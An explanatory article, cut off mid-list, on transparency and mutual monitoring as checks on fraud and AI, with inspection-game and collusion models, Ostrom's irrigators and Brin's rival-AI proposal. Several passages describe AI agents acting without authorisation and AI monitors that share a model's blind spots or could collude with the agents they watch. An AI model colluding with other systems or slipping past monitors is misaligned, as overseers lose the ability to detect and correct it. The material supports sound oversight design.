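# Transparency and mutual monitoring as checks on AI systems and fraud

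## The idea: make actions visible and let others watch

Transparency and mutual monitoring are two connected methods of keeping powerful or dishonest actors in check. Transparency, or exposure, means making an actor's actions or records visible to people or systems that the actor does not control. Mutual monitoring means that the parties watch one another. Reformers have proposed one or both for public officials, companies and the firms that vouch for the identity of websites, and since the 2020s for AI systems and the companies that build them. They expect that an actor that would cheat in private will hesitate when others can see it and have a reason to look.

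Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer buys five million disposable gloves a year. Most suppliers quote 10 cents a glove, but the officer buys from one that charges 12 and gives him or her a fifth of the difference in cash, a payment known as a kickback. The hospital loses $100,000 a year. The officer gets $20,000 of that and the supplier keeps the rest. As long as only the officer sees the quotations, nothing in the books looks odd, because the order, delivery and invoice all match.

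Now suppose the hospital publishes every quotation it receives and every price it pays. The bribe stays hidden because it never passes through the hospital's accounts, but anyone can find the overpayment it led to. A supplier that offered 10 cents can see that it lost to a bid of 12 cents. A colleague in accounts can ask why, and a journalist can compare the price with what the hospital in the next town pays. The officer has to consider all of them without knowing which, if any, will check.

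Schemes of this kind are common among the frauds that come to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, analysed 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Corruption, which includes bribes, kickbacks and conflicts of interest, occurred in 83% of cases where the main culprit worked in purchasing. Corruption schemes ran for a median of 12 months before being caught and caused a median loss of $150,000. Across all types of fraud, tips exposed 43% of cases and internal audit 15%. The figures cover only frauds that someone discovered and an examiner investigated, so they don't show how many kickbacks go undetected.

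### Four links

Publishing the glove prices hurts the officer only if four things happen in order: the records are visible, somebody looks at them, that person's report reaches someone who believes it, and a sanction follows, such as dismissal, a fine or a loss of trust. If each step succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it, only about 41% of the misconduct ends in a sanction (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Scholars of accountability use a similar scheme. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the concept across several disciplines and adopts three phases from Schillemans: an actor gives an account of its conduct, the audience questions it, and the audience passes judgment and decides on a sanction. These phases assume that an audience is already present. The four-link chain treats attention as a separate step because a published ledger may have no readers.

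Any one of the four links can fail while the other three work. The records may be visible but false. In ACFE's cases, 39% of schemes involved forged paper documents, 33% involved altered ones, and only 11% involved no concealment. For example, the purchasing officer could ask two friendly firms to quote 14 cents, which would make the 12-cent glove look cheap.

Even honest records don't work as a check if nobody reads them. Every patient and taxpayer gains a little from honest purchasing, whoever does the checking, but the person who checks gives up an afternoon. Someone who enjoys a shared benefit and leaves the work to others is a free rider, and public records encourage free riding on a large scale.

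A report can also fail to convince. The supplier that lost the contract is the most likely to complain, but it would have a motive to do so even if the officer were honest. A hospital that has heard several false accusations will discount the true one. ACFE found that whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels went most often to their direct supervisor (32%), who may be the wrong person to tell, since 49% of the frauds had at least two participants. Organisations with a formal reporting channel caught frauds after a median of 11 months, against 17 months at those without one. That comparison is suggestive at best, because an organisation that sets up a hotline probably does other things well too.

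The final step is the sanction. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, and 54% of cases went to law enforcement. Among the organisations that did not report to law enforcement, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Victims of fraud may therefore have their own reasons to keep it quiet, and the same reluctance can affect any arrangement that relies on them to punish it.

### Who watches, and who can see

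A watcher is anyone, human or AI, who can inspect exposed actions and report what is wrong. The hospital might rely on an appointed inspector, such as an auditor, who has the skill and authority to look and is paid to do it. But there are few auditors, and the officer knows exactly whom to deceive or bribe. Public scrutiny means watching that is open to anyone, with no appointed inspector. Nobody can bribe the whole public, but no particular person is obliged to look.

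Paying for confirmed reports creates a third kind of watcher, the informer who reports for money. The weak point is verification, because the reward also attracts made-up reports.

Peers know the most about each other's work. A colleague in the purchasing office knows what gloves normally cost and which supplier takes the purchasing officer to lunch, and employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's cases. But a peer has to keep working beside the person reported, and may be taking a share of the money. Rivals have no such ties, and they profit when a competitor falls, so they may keep looking without being paid to. However, they profit just as much if the accusation is false. In the same data, vendors supplied 11% of tips and competitors only 2%. The vendors probably include some who had lost business to a briber. The competitors' share may be low because they seldom see one another's records,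 and if so, it is poor evidence of what they would report if they could see them.

A separate choice, debated since long before computers, is who gets access. The hospital could show its quotations to the auditor alone, to all the bidders, or to the public. Narrow access protects patients' privacy and suppliers' trade secrets. It also keeps suppliers from seeing what the others charge, which may make it easier for them to keep prices up together. But everyone without access has to trust those who have it.

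### Bentham and Brandeis

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) described a prison in *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, a set of letters dated 1787 and published in 1791. His brother Samuel had devised the circular building. Cells line the outer wall, and an inspector sits behind blinds in a lodge at the centre. The prisoners can never tell whether the inspector is looking at them, so they behave as if he were. Bentham called this effect "the apparent omnipresence of the inspector". In terms of the chain, the design reduces what the second link requires, because a little real attention has a large effect when nobody knows where it falls.

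Bentham anticipated the objection that somebody has to watch the inspector, and he gave two answers. The head keeper would see everything the under-keepers did or failed to do as easily as he saw what the prisoners did, and any member of the public could visit. These visitors would assist a faithful head keeper and serve as witnesses and judges of an unfaithful one. Some would come to see a relative and others out of curiosity, but Bentham held that their motives were "perfectly immaterial" so long as they came.

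In his later constitutional writings, Bentham extended the idea of visitors into a theory of government. Tyler, in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, describes what Bentham called the Public Opinion Tribunal, which consisted of anyone in the world, citizen or not, who took an interest in what officials did. It had no fixed membership or rules, and it could act directly only through publicity. Under Bentham's scheme, officials also had a legal duty to produce the information the public needed, the state could neither ban nor tax political discussion, and the electorate could remove officials. For the courts, he listed nine kinds of case in which a judge might restrict publicity, including those where it would endanger an informant or violate someone's legitimate privacy, though he wanted a record kept even of evidence heard in private. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017) reads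 Bentham as recommending that people distrust public authorities in general and trust only those officials and institutions that prove themselves worthy of trust.

The most famous sentence on the subject, "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," comes from Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice. Schneier (2005), in *Brandeis Quote on Openness*, traces it to Harper's Weekly of 20 December 1913 and to the book that followed in 1914. Brandeis was criticizing a group of New York investment bankers who took large commissions for selling companies' shares and bonds to the public. Brandeis (1913), in *Other People's Money*, wanted bankers to print their commissions in large type on every circular and advertisement that invited people to buy, but did not ask the law to cap them.

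Brandeis insisted that filing the figures with a government office was not enough. He thought it would be like a food law that let manufacturers give a ministry their list of ingredients and leave the label blank. Britain had tried something similar for company promoters, and he blamed its failure partly on the statement going only to an official and partly on a clause that let investors waive their right to it. In his scheme, the buyers do the watching. Their own money is at stake, and their sanction is to refuse to invest it. As evidence that investors would use that power, he cited nine loans offered in London in the spring of 1913, worth about $136 million, of which the public took only around a tenth. This is weak evidence, because credit was tight at the time, as he admitted, and the explanation linking the poor sales to bankers' commissions came from a newspaper.

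Brandeis also gave an example of how watchers can be bought. A banker defended the fee on one share issue by explaining that he had had to split it among 57 participants. One was the president of a leading local bank, who got $10,000 of stock. Customers might have asked him what he thought of the shares, and the stock was there "to teach him not to shrug his shoulders". This is collusion, an agreement, open or tacit, between watcher and watched that misconduct will go unreported. Brandeis's remedy was to print the names of all the participants, so that investors could see whether their adviser was disinterested.

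### Why AI brings the idea back

Today the hospital might give the glove order to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, often alongside other agents. The agent collects quotations, negotiates, places orders and pays, perhaps thousands of times a day. Its underlying model comes from a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. The agent leaves a log, a running record of what a system did and when.

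Conventional software produced one output, such as a risk score, and a person could check whether it was right. An AI agent takes many steps with no human directly involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that it may silently delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data along the way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers supervise such agents, notes that an agent can reach the right output for the wrong reasons, so reviewers need to see its working as well. For example, a fair price on an invoice does not show whether the agent compared the bids or merely repeated last year's order.

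Sheer quantity is another problem. Managers call the number of subordinates one person can supervise a span of control, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already exceed the span of the human who is legally responsible for them. Adding a human reviewer may help less than expected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents outpace their overseers: people trust automated results too readily, approve requests by reflex, and in time lose the skill to judge the work. A reviewer is still assigned but no longer really checks, and this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it. Late discovery is also worse than it used to be, because some of what agents do is irreversible, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work against it.

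The same technology makes monitoring easier. Suppose the hospital places 50,000 orders a year and a careful check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, so the auditor checks only a sample of a few hundred. An AI monitor could read every order and compare each price with those at other hospitals. Disclosure was disappointing in the past largely because reading what was disclosed took so much work, and AI is quickly reducing that work. Cranefield and Oren would go further and design agents that demand explanations from one another and give them in return. The American writer David Brin has proposed having rival AIs expose each other's misdeeds, which he calls reciprocal accountability.

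Monitoring agents can be cheap and still unreliable. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that a monitoring agent faces the same risks as the agents it monitors, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. The second objection is a reminder that looking is only one link of four. The first is harder to answer. If the purchasing agent and its auditor run on the same model, a forged quotation that deceives one will quite likely deceive the other, and if the two can talk to each other, they might also collude.

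Bentham could treat visitors' motives as immaterial because he assumed that visitors would come. Curiosity may well fill a prison gallery, but it will hardly get anyone through two thousand pages of a glove ledger, and a rival who does read that far has something to gain from a false accusation. Whether exposure restrains anyone therefore depends on whether the watchers, be they people or systems, have reason to keep watching and to tell the truth.

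## When watching pays: the incentives worked out

The inspection game is the standard model for situations where one party may cheat and another may inspect. Each decides without knowing the other's choice. In the hospital, the actor is the purchasing officer and the watcher is a colleague in accounts. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. A rigged order brings the officer a gain g of 10 if the colleague doesn't inspect. If the colleague inspects, the officer loses the job and pays a fine, at a total cost F of 40. Inspecting takes a few days of the colleague's time, at a cost c of 1, and the hospital pays a reward r of 20 for catching a rigged order.

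| | Colleague looks | Colleague doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Officer cheats | Officer −40, colleague +19 | Officer +10, colleague 0 |
| Officer stays honest | Officer 0, colleague −1 | Officer 0, colleague 0 |

If the colleague always looked, the officer would never cheat, so looking would be a waste of time. But if the colleague never looked, the officer would always cheat, and a single look would earn the colleague 19. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, with probabilities at which neither can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

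If the colleague looks with probability q, cheating brings the officer (1 − q)g − qF on average, and honesty brings 0. The two are equal when q = g/(g + F), which is 10/50, or 20%. If the officer cheats with probability p, looking brings the colleague pr − c on average. This is 0 when p = c/r, which is 1/20, or 5%.

### Penalties and rewards

In the model, if the hospital doubles the penalty to 80, the officer still cheats 5% of the time and the colleague checks less often.

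| | Colleague looks | Officer cheats | Officer cheats unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Penalty F doubled to 80 | 11% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Reward r doubled to 40 | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |

The penalty directly affects only the officer's payoff, which determines how often the colleague has to look. Right after the penalty increases, a 20% chance of being watched is more than enough to deter the officer from cheating. But the colleague then finds nothing, loses 1 on every look, and cuts back. Once the colleague looks less than 11% of the time, cheating is worthwhile again. The result of the heavier penalty is that the colleague looks less often and slightly more cheating goes unseen than before.

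The chance of being caught depends on the choices of someone who responds to what people do. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, trace this point to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the common mistake of treating that chance as fixed.

With a larger reward, cheating has to fall further before the colleague no longer finds it worthwhile to look. Doubling the reward doesn't cost the hospital more, because it pays out half as often. But a larger reward also makes lying more attractive, so raising it without improving the checking of reports encourages false ones. If a made-up accusation has a one in ten chance of convincing the hospital, a reward of 20 makes lying profitable unless a rejected accusation costs the accuser more than about 2.2. With a reward of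 40, that figure rises to about 4.4.

The claim that penalties don't reduce cheating rests on assumptions that often fail. The most important is that the watcher reacts to how much cheating there is. Suppose the hospital commits to auditing a random 25% of orders, whatever the auditors find. Cheating then brings the officer 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 on average, so the officer stops. Under this commitment, a heavier penalty helps because it lowers the audit rate needed to deter cheating from just over 20% to just over 11%. But the commitment is hard to keep when audits find nothing year after year. Designers of blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly, call their version of this problem the verifier's dilemma.

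The model also assumes that looking always exposes the cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a probability λ that an inspection succeeds. If the colleague spots only half of the rigged orders examined, the colleague has to look 40% of the time and the officer cheats 10% of the time, both double the earlier results. Forged quotations therefore make checking less worthwhile for everybody, as well as helping a cheat escape a particular check.

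Finally, the model describes a balance that real groups may never reach. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated citizens and inspectors who copy whoever did better in a recent encounter. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles until, by chance, one kind of behaviour dies out. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely when they were in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. These results restore some role for punishment, but they depend on the simulation's rule that nobody can adopt a behaviour once no one is left to copy, whereas a real purchasing officer can think of taking a bribe without having seen it done.

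### Many watchers

Many people could check published records, but usually nobody pays them to. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which one person's effort is enough for everyone. Here, each of n people gains b if at least one of them checks, and anyone who checks gives up c.

Someone who looks is sure to get b − c. Someone who doesn't look gets b if at least one other person looks, and nothing otherwise. If each of the n people has probability x of not looking, the two options have the same expected payoff when b − c = b(1 − xⁿ⁻¹), so x is the (n − 1)th root of c/b. The probability that nobody looks is xⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)). If looking costs a fifth of what each person gains from it, the results are as follows.

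| Number of watchers | Each one looks | Nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding watchers makes it more likely that nobody looks. *Let George Do It* connects the model with the economist Mancur Olson's claim that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to provide itself with any shared good. But however large the group, the chance that nobody looks never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here. If software cut the cost of looking to a tenth, that limit would fall to 2%, so making a public ledger easier to read helps more than adding readers.

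The members who stay away may be second-order free riders, who obey the rules but leave the watching and punishing to others. Researchers study this problem in laboratory games where players can pay to punish one another. Diekmann (1993) lists punishing a broken norm among the uses of the model, and notes that it has other equilibria, in which one particular person acts and everyone else relies on them. A group usually can't reach one of these without coordination, which is a reason to have a rota or an appointed inspector even where the records are open to all.

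The result also depends on whether volunteers make the job easier for one another. When they do, as in Amir, Machowska and Tian's *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, a larger group can be more likely to get it done. Private rewards matter too, because groups neglect to look mainly when the benefit of looking goes to everybody. If three colleagues in the inspection game compete for a single reward of 20, someone still looks at 20% of orders, and cheating rises only from 5% to about 5.4%.

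### Buying silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) drops the assumption, made so far, that watchers report whatever they find. In its example, a worker makes parts, an engineer tests a sample, and the owner sees only the engineer's report. If the owner could see every payment between the two, a fixed salary would give the engineer no reason to lie, and the owner could pay the worker based on the report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both do best when the engineer reports few faults and they share the gain. The owner then gains nothing by hiring the engineer. This is an extreme case because the owner sees only the report. An owner who also saw some sign of the parts' true quality could tie the engineer's pay to it.

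The secret reward is often a favour rather than cash. As evidence that such coalitions exist, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French public enterprises mostly sided with the employees they supervised. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds that the worker may pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. The supervisor then has no findings to report, and so no false report to defend.

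In the hospital example, an officer who is reported loses the gain of 10 and pays a penalty of 40, for a total loss of 50. The colleague earns 20 for reporting, so any bribe between 20 and 50 for staying silent leaves both better off than a report would. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that, in general, a watcher will hide a discovery unless the reward, minus any expected fine for a disputed accusation, is at least as large as what the cheat would lose. With one colleague, the hospital would have to raise the reward from 20 to 50.

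A better option is to add colleagues who have the evidence. If there are three, each can claim the reward of 20 when the other two keep quiet, so the officer must pay each of them at least 20 for their silence. The total of 60 is more than the officer would lose by being exposed. Two colleagues would not be enough, because bribing them would cost only 40. In general, bribery stops being worthwhile once the number of watchers times the reward exceeds what the cheat would lose if exposed.

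Heavier penalties look even worse by this measure. If F were 80, the officer would pay up to 90, and the hospital would need five colleagues instead of three. With the original penalty and a reward of 40, it would need only two.

All three colleagues need to be able to make the claim. In the inspection game, nobody checks most orders, and when someone does, the officer may have to bribe only that person. Keeping the record open protects the hospital here, because a bribe then buys silence only until someone else reads the file, and the officer can't know how many more bribes will follow.

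The total of 60 also assumes that the three bargain separately. If they bargain as a group and the hospital pays only the first to report, the group can earn no more than 20 by reporting, so a bribe of more than 20 will buy all three. An employer who can order all three to keep quiet has the same effect. Watchers can also fail together without any agreement. If three auditors each miss 30% of rigged orders for unrelated reasons, only 2.7% get past all three. If they miss the same orders, as three copies of one AI model might, 30% get past all three, and the second and third auditors add nothing.

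Two people who monitor each other can agree to keep quiet without either paying the other. Suppose two purchasing officers at different hospitals have each found evidence against the other. If both report, each earns 20 for reporting and loses 50 for being reported, a net loss of 30. If both keep quiet, neither loses anything. In a single encounter each would still report, because reporting adds 20 whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the public benefits when the players fail to cooperate. But if the two expect to deal with each other for years, each can agree to stay quiet in future only if the other stays quiet now. Tirole makes a similar point about long relationships within firms, and suggests it as one reason why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post.

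A threat can replace a bribe. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an actor who can punish the person who reports. A believable threat to do the colleague 20 worth of harm cancels the reward, and it costs the officer nothing if it works. If only one person could have known, the officer can tell from any response by the hospital who reported. Having more possible informants also gives some protection against threats.

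### Who watches the watcher?

If a watcher may be lazy or corrupt, somebody has to check the watcher, and then somebody has to check that person. Hurwicz's Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about this problem. Hurwicz thought the regress could end in several ways. Some rules need no guard, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom Hurwicz called intervenors, are honest and have the standing to keep others honest. Where supervisors hold elected office, voters can vote out those who tolerate corruption.

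Self-interest can also motivate people to expose corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials broke the ring with a sting operation. They were not elected, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

The lecture also includes a small model of mutual monitoring. The first of three guards protects a treasure. The second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third, so every guard is watched. But Hurwicz assumed that watching makes people honest, which is the point in dispute. Strulovici objects that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, because each guard has some hold over the guard who watches them.

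Strulovici instead analyses a chain in which each monitor is checked by a new one. The monitors have no ethical motives, investigations sometimes fail, and any two neighbours can strike a corrupt deal. To keep a monitor from taking a bribe to stay silent, the reward for reporting must at least match the fine on the person reported. But a reward that large tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. Only the next monitor can deter this, and doing so requires a heavier fine. The next monitor then needs a larger reward, and so on without end. If rewards have any upper limit, honest investigation fails somewhere along the chain, and earlier monitors who foresee this have no reason to investigate honestly either. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically.

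This collapse may be less of a threat in practice. If investigating costs 1, rewards can go up to 1,000 and half of all investigations succeed, the proof shows only that rewards must grow by at least about one part in 2,000 per round. Monitors might therefore have to reason back from more than 10,000 rounds ahead to anticipate the end, and few people would. Strulovici also notes that using several monitors at each level may make collusion harder, though they would then have to agree on their findings.

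### Testing watchers with planted violations

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) opens with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Only Bob will know whether they match. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

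Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

The payments can be worked out from a second example in Rahman's paper. Suppose Ann takes money one night in ten and counting takes Bob effort worth $1. Bob receives $10 for a correct report on a night when Ann took money and about $1.11 for a correct report on any other night. If he counts every night, he earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting his effort. If he always reports "no mismatch" without counting, he is right nine times in ten and earns $1 on average. If he always reports a mismatch, he is right one time in ten and also averages $1. Raising both payments slightly makes counting his best choice.

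Taken literally, the deal means Bob would lose his pay for reporting a mismatch when a waiter stole something, since Ann took nothing that night. He would usually still do best to report it, because the payment is larger on nights when Ann has planted one, but a practical version would also have to reward confirmed thefts.

Planted violations also solve a problem in the inspection game, where some cheating persists because the colleague has no reason to look unless there is something to find. If the hospital plants rigged orders in slightly more than 5% of the files and pays 20 for each one found, the colleague gains on average from looking even when the officer never cheats. The colleague can then look at every order, and real cheating can fall to zero. The hospital pays about 1 per order in rewards, compared with 0.2 in the original game.

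Rahman gives several real examples. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto baggage screeners' monitors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into those workers judge.

Rahman acknowledges two weaknesses in the arrangement. First, the rarer the planted violations, the larger the payment for finding one has to be. If violations were planted one night in a hundred, Ann would owe Bob $100 for finding one. Second, the arrangement is vulnerable to collusion. The test works only while the watcher doesn't know which violations are planted, so anyone who does know can sell that information. Rahman notes that a second worker would make it possible to design incentives that resist collusion,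 so the remedy, as with bribery, is another independent person.

### Paying AI auditors for vigilance

Planting a violation is harder in an AI company than in a cash till, because a government can't readily ask a frontier developer to build an unsafe system now and then to see whether the auditor notices. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) model what a government could do instead when it can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

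In the model, a good auditor has invested in tools and staff, and its payoff before any government payment is 1 lower than a poor auditor's. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to cut corners, and many learn to be careful only when the auditor is good.

One option, a bounty of 1.2 for every unsafe company caught, fails completely because companies with good auditors act safely. Those auditors catch nobody, so they never recover the 1 they invested. They stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because good auditors would still catch nobody.

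The second option is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. A good auditor with careful companies keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 ahead. A poor auditor's companies are unsafe, so the auditor returns the payment and is left with 0. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that imitate their more successful peers. With the second option, good auditing spread and companies took fewer risks, though some auditors still grew complacent for a time.

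Bounties work better in the inspection game because the officer can't see whether the colleague is watching. A payment per catch motivates watchers only while the watched party is unsure of being watched. When the level of monitoring is public, it mainly deters wrongdoing, and a bounty pays nothing for deterrence.

The second option depends on the government finding out what the auditors missed, which the model assumes always happens. If the government learned of only half the failures, a poor auditor would keep 0.6 on average and do better than a good one. The payment would then have to exceed 2 to restore the incentive. In the model, larger payments also encourage strict auditing where the risk is too low to justify it. The benefits were weaker when the simulation had only about 10 AI companies, which is probably closer to the real number at the frontier.

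### Irrigators who watch each other

These are all models, so they don't show that people behave this way. The best-known field evidence on mutual monitoring comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water for generations. One of her design principles for such arrangements is that the monitors are users or are at least partly accountable to the users.

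In many of these communities, watching took almost no effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water, the next in line has every reason to arrive on time and see that the previous turn ends, and the farmer whose turn it is will notice anyone who starts early. Ostrom describes monitoring in these systems as a by-product of each farmer's wish to use a full turn. In the inspection game's terms, c is close to zero and the watcher's own water is the reward. Those who caught a rule-breaker also gained status, a private benefit they didn't have to share with second-order free riders. Where communities hired guards, the farmers watched the guards as well as each other, so one lapse did not make the whole arrangement fail.

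Ostrom (1990) describes arrangements that match several of the models. In Alicante, Spain, the irrigation community posted a notice outside the tavern listing how much water each named farmer had received in the last round, who had bought more at auction and at what price. Anyone at the tavern could check a neighbour's figure. In the northern Philippines, irrigation societies called zanjeras gave their officials plots at the tail end of the canals as compensation. Water reached those plots only if it got past everyone upstream, so the officials' harvests depended on doing the job well.

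A federation of nine zanjeras had to rebuild its dam whenever the river destroyed it, which in some years happened three or four times. Each work team took a section where it could see the other teams' progress. Members owed an average of about 39 days of hard and sometimes dangerous unpaid work a year, and attendance was about 94%.

Ostrom derived her principles from arrangements that had lasted, so they are better evidence of what can work than of how often it does. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies that tested the principles. In a working-paper version of the review, they found that the principles held up but should be read as raising the odds of success, not guaranteeing it. They were also unsure whether the principles apply at every scale. That doubt matters here because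 the farmers knew each other, met constantly and could see a full ditch for themselves. People checking a company's accounts or an AI agent's log have none of these advantages unless someone designs the arrangement to provide them.

### Conditions to test

The models and the field evidence suggest eight conditions, each of which can fail on its own.

1. Watchers can see what the actor really did, in a record that the actor can't tailor for them and that stays open to later readers.
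2. Looking is worth its cost to at least one watcher even when cheating is rare. A bounty fails this test once there is nothing left to catch.
3. Some particular person or system has a duty to look, a private reward for it or a loss to avoid, so that the watchers can't all leave it to one another.
4. Silencing everyone who could report would cost the cheat more than a report would. Threats and traded silence count here as well as money.
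5. The watchers don't share an employer, a dependence on the actor or a blind spot.
6. A false report costs its author more than it is likely to earn, which requires someone able to check reports reliably.
7. Somebody tests the watchers, or the watchers themselves suffer when they miss something.
8. A confirmed report leads to a sanction that outweighs the gain. If one cheat in five comes to light, the penalty has to be more than four times what cheating brings in.

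## David Brin's proposal that rival AIs report one another

Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, has argued since the 1990s that free societies restrain powerful people by letting others see and criticise what they do. In 2023 he extended the argument to AI systems, which he wants to set against one another. This proposal relies on the same reasoning, so weaknesses in his case for watching people tend to apply to AIs too.

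### Two cities full of cameras

Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998) assumes that nobody can stop the spread of cameras and databases. Privacy laws might restrain ordinary people, but the police, the rich and the technically skilled would keep their devices and make them smaller. The choice left to citizens is whether they can watch too, particularly the people watching them.

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the book's first chapter, Brin compares two imaginary cities with a camera on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can use a wristwatch to view any street camera and can also look into police headquarters, including the room where officers monitor the cameras, but homes are off limits. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter in the second city is careful about the teenager's rights because she knows strangers may be watching. Brin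 admits he would find it hard to get used to either city, but thinks the second is clearly better.

He also argues that openness can protect privacy. People in a restaurant rarely stare at other tables, partly because someone would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a nosy diner could poke a hole in one and watch unseen.

Brin reports that after the English town of King's Lynn installed 60 cameras, crime in and near the watched areas fell to a seventieth of its former level. That figure, if right, helps explain why cameras would spread. But it isn't evidence about what happens when citizens can also watch the police, because the footage in King's Lynn went to the police, as in the first city.

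An open camera network also needs viewers. Brin told Switch, a San José State University journal, that people might join groups that watch on their behalf, or leave the job to software. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, raised a problem that more viewers wouldn't solve. Politicians reward campaign donors with favours such as import quotas on sugar, and they go unpunished even when voters know about it, because each voter loses too little to vote differently.

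According to The Register's *The Transparent Society revisited* (2008), Michael Froomkin told a conference that many people had laughed at or reviled David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*. Ten years after publication, it was still in print and scholars still cited it, though few would publicly admit to agreeing with it.

### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that mutual exposure works only between people of similar power. A police officer who stops someone and reads their identity card can search databases, open a record in their name or put them on a watch list. The person can ask to see the officer's card too, but can do very little with the name on it.

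Schneier compared a person's existing power to an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gave no formula, but an example with invented numbers shows the effect. In this example, the value of information is its amount raised to an exponent, which is 1 for the citizen and 2 for the officer. If each has 3 units of information about the other, the citizen's information is worth 3 and the officer's is worth 9. If each learns 3 more units, the values rise to 6 and 36, so the gap grows from 6 to 30.

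Schneier therefore favoured exposing officials, which narrows the gap, and opposed exposing ordinary people, which widens it. One of his examples was Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested in 2005 over a shooting. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. Shortly after the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15. They also charged the detective with perjury.

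Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrecy makes the problem of the exponent worse, because powerful people can do the most with information that nobody else has. His remedy was to set elites against each other, as when unions confront management or regulators confront tycoons. Ordinary people could also raise their own exponent by pooling their influence in campaign groups. He asked who would decide which people were powerful enough to expose, since the powerful would probably write the definition and exploit every exception.

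As Brin noted, he and Schneier agree about pointing cameras at the police. Schneier has the stronger case on whether ordinary people should be equally visible, because Brin's remedies depend on exposing elites and organising citizens, and neither requires citizens to expose their own lives. Brin's worry about definitions is valid, but a law can name offices, such as police officer or minister, without ranking everyone by power. Brin also conceded that elites keep finding new ways to collude in secret, which matters more in his AI proposal because the watchers there are all elites.

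### The proposal for AI

Brin sketched the idea in an earlier blog post. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes emerging technologies, quotes him as saying that humans would feel safest if they could look up and see a great diversity of "mega minds" holding one another to account. It says the roboticist Hans Moravec took the same approach in his book *Mind Children* about twenty years earlier.

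Brin published the full version in Wired in 2023 as *Give Every AI a Soul*. He argues that people usually imagine future AI as a few systems run by giant companies or states, as a swarm that copies itself everywhere, or as a single all-powerful machine. He likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. In his view, none of them offers a way to hold AIs accountable, so he proposes a four-part alternative.

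1. **Separate individuals.** AIs take the form of distinct entities of roughly equal competitive strength. In the hospital example, the purchasing agent, the agent that audits it and the suppliers' sales agents would each have a name and a history, so an investigator could trace a bribe to one of them.
2. **An identity tied to hardware.** Each highly capable AI keeps a "Soul Kernel" in the memory of one particular computer, though most of its work can happen elsewhere. The kernel works like a driving licence. A customer or a rival sends it a query, and the answer confirms that a known AI is behind the job. Less capable AIs need a registered one to vouch for them.
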